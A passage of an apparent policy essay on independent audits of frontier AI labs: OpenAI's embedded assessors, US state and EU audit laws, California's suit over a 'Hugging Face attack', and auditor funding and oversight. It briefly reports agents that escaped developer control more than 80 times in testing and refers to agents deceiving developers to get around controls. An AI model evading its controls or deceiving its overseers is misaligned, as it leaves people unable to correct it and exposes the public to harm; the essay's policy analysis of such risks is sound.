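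OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. This restriction matters because including such models can change the findings, as it did at Anthropic, where METR's estimate of the speedup rose when it included unreleased models. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee, which lets it bypass OpenAI's executives, although the committee is part of the wider OpenAI organisation.

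Goodfire's assessment looks least like an audit. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and will publish findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That refusal may be some evidence of independence. Goodfire could still find problems that other assessors miss, but a team whose main task is to help developers improve a model isn't in a good position to judge those developers publicly.

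### Objections to OpenAI's terms

Critics say these arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors will investigate and has given them very different terms. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord and left out the September pledge.

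OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can use a process to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for testing important safety claims.

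Some of the restrictions have a plausible security purpose. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Using company devices on site and screening assessors for conflicts of interest would reduce the risk of a more serious leak. But security concerns don't explain why an assessor already on site should need permission to talk to an employee who approaches them.

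The critics have the stronger case on whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. But assessors may not need an employee's full access to test a narrow claim, and METR will be free to set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.

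## Who can compel access, appoint the auditor and publish the result

OpenAI could decide which employees its assessors spoke to because no American law required it to give them any access. Several governments have begun to write rules for AI audits. How much these rules help depends on who can demand data, choose the auditor, punish false statements and publish the result.

Illinois has the strictest audit rule in the United States. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI. Starting in 2028, the Act requires yearly audits of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

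California's governor signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a scheme by 2028 for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires auditors to register from 2029 if they audit the controls an AI company needs in order to comply with state law. Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, makes developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither it nor SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, examine models itself.

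| | Who can demand data | Who chooses the auditor | Largest fine for a developer's false statement | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The auditor, if the material is reasonably necessary | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | A redacted audit report |
| California | The auditor has no right to data | The developer | $1 million, under SB 53 | The developer's safety documents, but no audit report |
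| New York | No audit required | No audit required | $1 million, then $3 million | The developer's safety documents |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission need not publish its evaluation |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it gives no one the power to compel access, appoint the auditor or publish the result. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors.

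### What auditors can demand

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to give its auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. The developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note taking and copying. The audit provisions don't say who decides what is necessary if the developer and auditor disagree, and they don't mention staff interviews or model tests. A developer that withheld records might be fined for failing to have a proper audit, but the Act doesn't list refusing access as a separate violation.

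The audit mainly checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework. The Act lists topics the framework must cover, such as the theft of weights and the risks of using models internally, but the developer decides what to promise about each, much as a company chooses many of the controls in its SOC 2 report. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass. The auditor's task may be broader, though, because the auditor must check compliance with the whole section of the Act, which also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Read literally, this would include checking whether the developer's public claims about safety are misleading.

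Illinois will also require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours, but it defines them narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which is not known to have injured anyone, would probably count only if the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls and the deception had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The reports may therefore give an auditor a very incomplete list of incidents.

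Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. However, the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

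Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified private evaluators from outside the company test their riskiest models. They are excused if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. A public call open for 20 business days can count as looking. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also means that a shortage reduces outside testing.

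### Choosing the auditor and punishing lies

Every American rule leaves the choice of auditor to the developer. Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. But a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, and the Illinois Act doesn't limit how long it can keep a friendly one. In Gujarat, a court barred auditors from working for the same factory more than three years in a row, but they still reported what the factories wanted.

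AB 1405 goes further on conflicts of interest. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't assess systems they materially helped to build or operate, or look for a job with the company during the audit. A firm in Goodfire's position, helping OpenAI debug its training runs, probably couldn't carry out a registered audit of that work. Former company employees who worked on the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

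The fines for false statements in the American laws are probably too small to deter a large company by themselves. Suppose a false statement is worth $50 million to a developer because it can release a model a few weeks earlier. If the only penalty is a $1 million fine, then by the deterrence formula, lying is profitable unless the chance of being caught is above 98%. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $300 million, and the threshold would fall to 14%. These calculations leave out lawsuits and lost customers, which could cost a developer far more than an Illinois fine. Illinois also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects developers that make honest mistakes but gives dishonest ones a defense they can try to use.

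### Publishing the result

An Illinois developer must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report. It can remove trade secrets and material that might endanger security or public safety, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The auditor has no stated right to challenge a redaction. State officials who ask for the report are also entitled only to a redacted copy under this provision, so they might need a subpoena to see the rest.

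In California, a registered auditor must list in its report any material gaps in the evidence or access it was given. This rule is useful, but the auditor gives the report to the company, which doesn't have to show it to anyone. The organisations designated under SB 813 must report each year to the state on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at any company, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

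The drafts of SB 813 gave developers a much stronger reason to hire an auditor. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under one early version, a developer sued over harm caused by its model could have used certification as a defence. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Developers therefore have less reason to volunteer for an audit, but a lenient auditor can't sell them protection from lawsuits.

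DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft from federal legislators, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license and oversee verification organisations and large developers would have to hire one. The Illinois law lets developers follow a federal regime instead of the state's, but only if the federal regime also requires independent audits.

### What California's suit against OpenAI could reveal

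A lawsuit can force a developer to hand over records it would not show an auditor. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his office called the attack entirely foreseeable because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

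The state's investigation has already added to the public record. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the allegation of about 80 incidents came from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company counted these incidents itself, and they are not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office also served OpenAI with a subpoena in October. The state argues in its complaint that the true extent of the violations is still unknown because OpenAI has not been open about them.

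If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal messages and test logs and question employees under oath. This is better access than any of OpenAI's assessors has, and the state doesn't need OpenAI's permission to question a particular employee. Lawyers could compare OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards with what its staff wrote at the time, and ask how OpenAI counted its incidents and what it left out.

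The public might see little of the evidence that the two sides exchange in a lawsuit. Courts often let companies mark documents as confidential when they hand them over, and most of those documents never reach a public file. A settlement could end the case before trial, but it can also open records. When tobacco companies settled with Minnesota in 1998, they agreed to keep an archive of millions of pages of their internal documents open to the public.

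The financial penalties may matter less than the documents or a court order. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, but the court might count them differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. A court order could require outside supervision. Volkswagen's guilty plea, for example, required an independent monitor for three years. But litigation is slow and usually starts after something has gone wrong.

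### The Facebook users missing from a dataset

Large online platforms faced similar demands for data before AI companies did. In 2018 Facebook began working with Social Science One, a project run by academics, to give researchers data on how people used links on the site. The data were meant to cover users in the United States and elsewhere.

In August 2021 Facebook published a report on the most widely viewed posts and links in the United States. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, compared the report's figures with those in the researchers' dataset and found that they didn't match. Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out the roughly half of its American users whose political leanings it couldn't detect. It apologised and called the omission a technical error.

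The missing half of users was not random. People who engage with politics probably share different links from people who don't, so studies based on the American data could have been biased, and a larger sample wouldn't have fixed that. Giglietto noticed the gap only because Facebook had published overlapping figures for another purpose.

### Audits under Europe's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits to the European ones. In both cases the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, but the European law is stricter in some ways. A platform can't keep the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. If it removes confidential material from the published report, it must send regulators the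 complete version and explain the removals.

Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann examined the law's audit rules in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), before the first reports came out. They warned that traditional audit firms might reduce auditing to standard procedures, with tight deadlines and layers of subcontractors, and crowd out more ambitious ways of testing algorithms. Large accounting firms later carried out many of the first audits. That doesn't prove the audits were poor, but these firms are better known for checking procedures than for measuring how an algorithm affects its users.

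Since October 2025, the Digital Services Act has also let researchers apply to a national regulator for a platform's non-public data, so they don't have to rely on the platform's goodwill. A platform that objects because of security or trade secrets has to suggest another way of providing the data, and the regulator decides. None of the American AI laws has a similar procedure for settling disputes over an auditor's access.

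A legal right to data doesn't guarantee that the data are complete. In 2025 AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, tested the service TikTok uses to give researchers information about its videos. It looked up videos from viewing records that volunteers had donated. For no apparent reason, the service returned nothing for about one in eight of them, including advertisements and some of TikTok's own official videos. AI Forensics could detect these gaps because it had the donated records to check the service against.

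In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because X had not given researchers proper access to public data. The fine came more than two years after the Act began to apply to the largest platforms.

### Who pays for audits

METR refuses payment for its risk assessments, but the free computing it gets from companies can be worth a lot. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in AI model credits, which OpenAI provided free. That amount is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit. METR used a model from the same family as those that had taken part in the attack. An auditor without free credits would have to raise that money or read much less of the evidence.

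METR relies on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists. Donors can't reward an auditor for a lenient report as easily as a client can. But they may lose interest, and some people with money to give to AI safety made it from shares in AI companies.

With a pooled fund like Gujarat's, companies would no longer pay their auditors directly, and a government could still charge the industry for the fund. Illinois already requires each large developer to pay a share of the state's cost of administering the Act. The state could collect audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself, but the Act doesn't provide for this.

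Insurers could also pay for audits. They have a reason to want accurate inspections because they pay for accidents, and in the nineteenth century some American insurers inspected the steam boilers they covered. But their interest is limited to what they might have to pay. Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and its policy pays at most $100 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $1 million, so the insurer has much less reason to pay for a thorough audit than the public does.

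A government can fund evaluators through taxes, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute. These evaluators don't depend on a client for money, but they still need a legal right of access or the developer's consent.

### Who checks the auditors

AB 1405 gives a state agency limited power to supervise auditors. Anyone will be able to report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. Auditors must also keep their evidence for ten years, so investigators will be able to examine it. But if only the company sees the audit report, few outsiders will know enough to complain, and the company has no reason to complain about a lenient audit.

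Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to supervise financial auditors. Its inspectors re-examine a selection of audits without waiting for complaints, and companies and brokers fund the board through fees. In about 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022, the board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A similar board for AI auditors would need its own expert inspectors and access to the confidential evidence the auditors saw.

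BSA, a software industry group, objected that SB 813's state scheme for designating auditors was premature because California had no general requirement for AI audits and hadn't decided what they should evaluate. That is a fair criticism of the order in which California is acting, but Illinois will need competent auditors by 2028, and an audit requirement isn't much use if nobody is qualified to do the audits.

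The field may also be too small to cover companies this large. That depends on what the law requires. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI needs six people for four months, or two person-years. Ten similar assessments a year would take 20 full-time people, which seems achievable. But Apollo is testing only four claims, and continuous audits with access to everything would need far more staff. AI companies also compete for the same experts, and conflict-of-interest rules may bar people who recently left a company from auditing it. As a result, large accounting firms will probably do much of the mandatory work, at least at first, with help from a few technical specialists.

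### Protection for employees who talk to auditors

The Illinois law protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the Act, but only if they are responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents and make the report to a recipient listed in the Act. Those recipients include the state agency, the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not the auditor. An employee who gave an auditor the same information might have some protection under the state's general whistleblower law, but this Act doesn't clearly provide any.

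California's SB 53 has a similar list and also leaves out auditors. It lets covered employees sue an employer that retaliates and recover their legal fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. In the EU, the general whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, but they also mainly protect reports to the employer or the authorities.

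Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting system and to give anyone who raises a concern monthly updates on what they have done about it. An auditor that asked for every report from the past year could learn which systems worried the staff without having to identify or interview anyone. The developer would still control the reports, and the Act doesn't explicitly give the auditor access to them, though they may well count as reasonably necessary material.

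AB 1405 protects a different group, the auditor's own staff, who are among the few people likely to know that a report is too lenient. An audit firm can't punish employees for telling the state that the firm is breaking the rules, or use their contracts to stop them. These protections would not have covered Dinesh Thakur, who worked for Ranbaxy rather than for an auditor.

The simplest improvement would be to add registered auditors to the list of people employees can safely report to. A legislature could also ban contracts that require auditors to tell a company when one of its employees approaches them, as Apollo's agreement does for employees OpenAI hasn't approved. Companies could reasonably ask auditors to keep trade secrets confidential in return.
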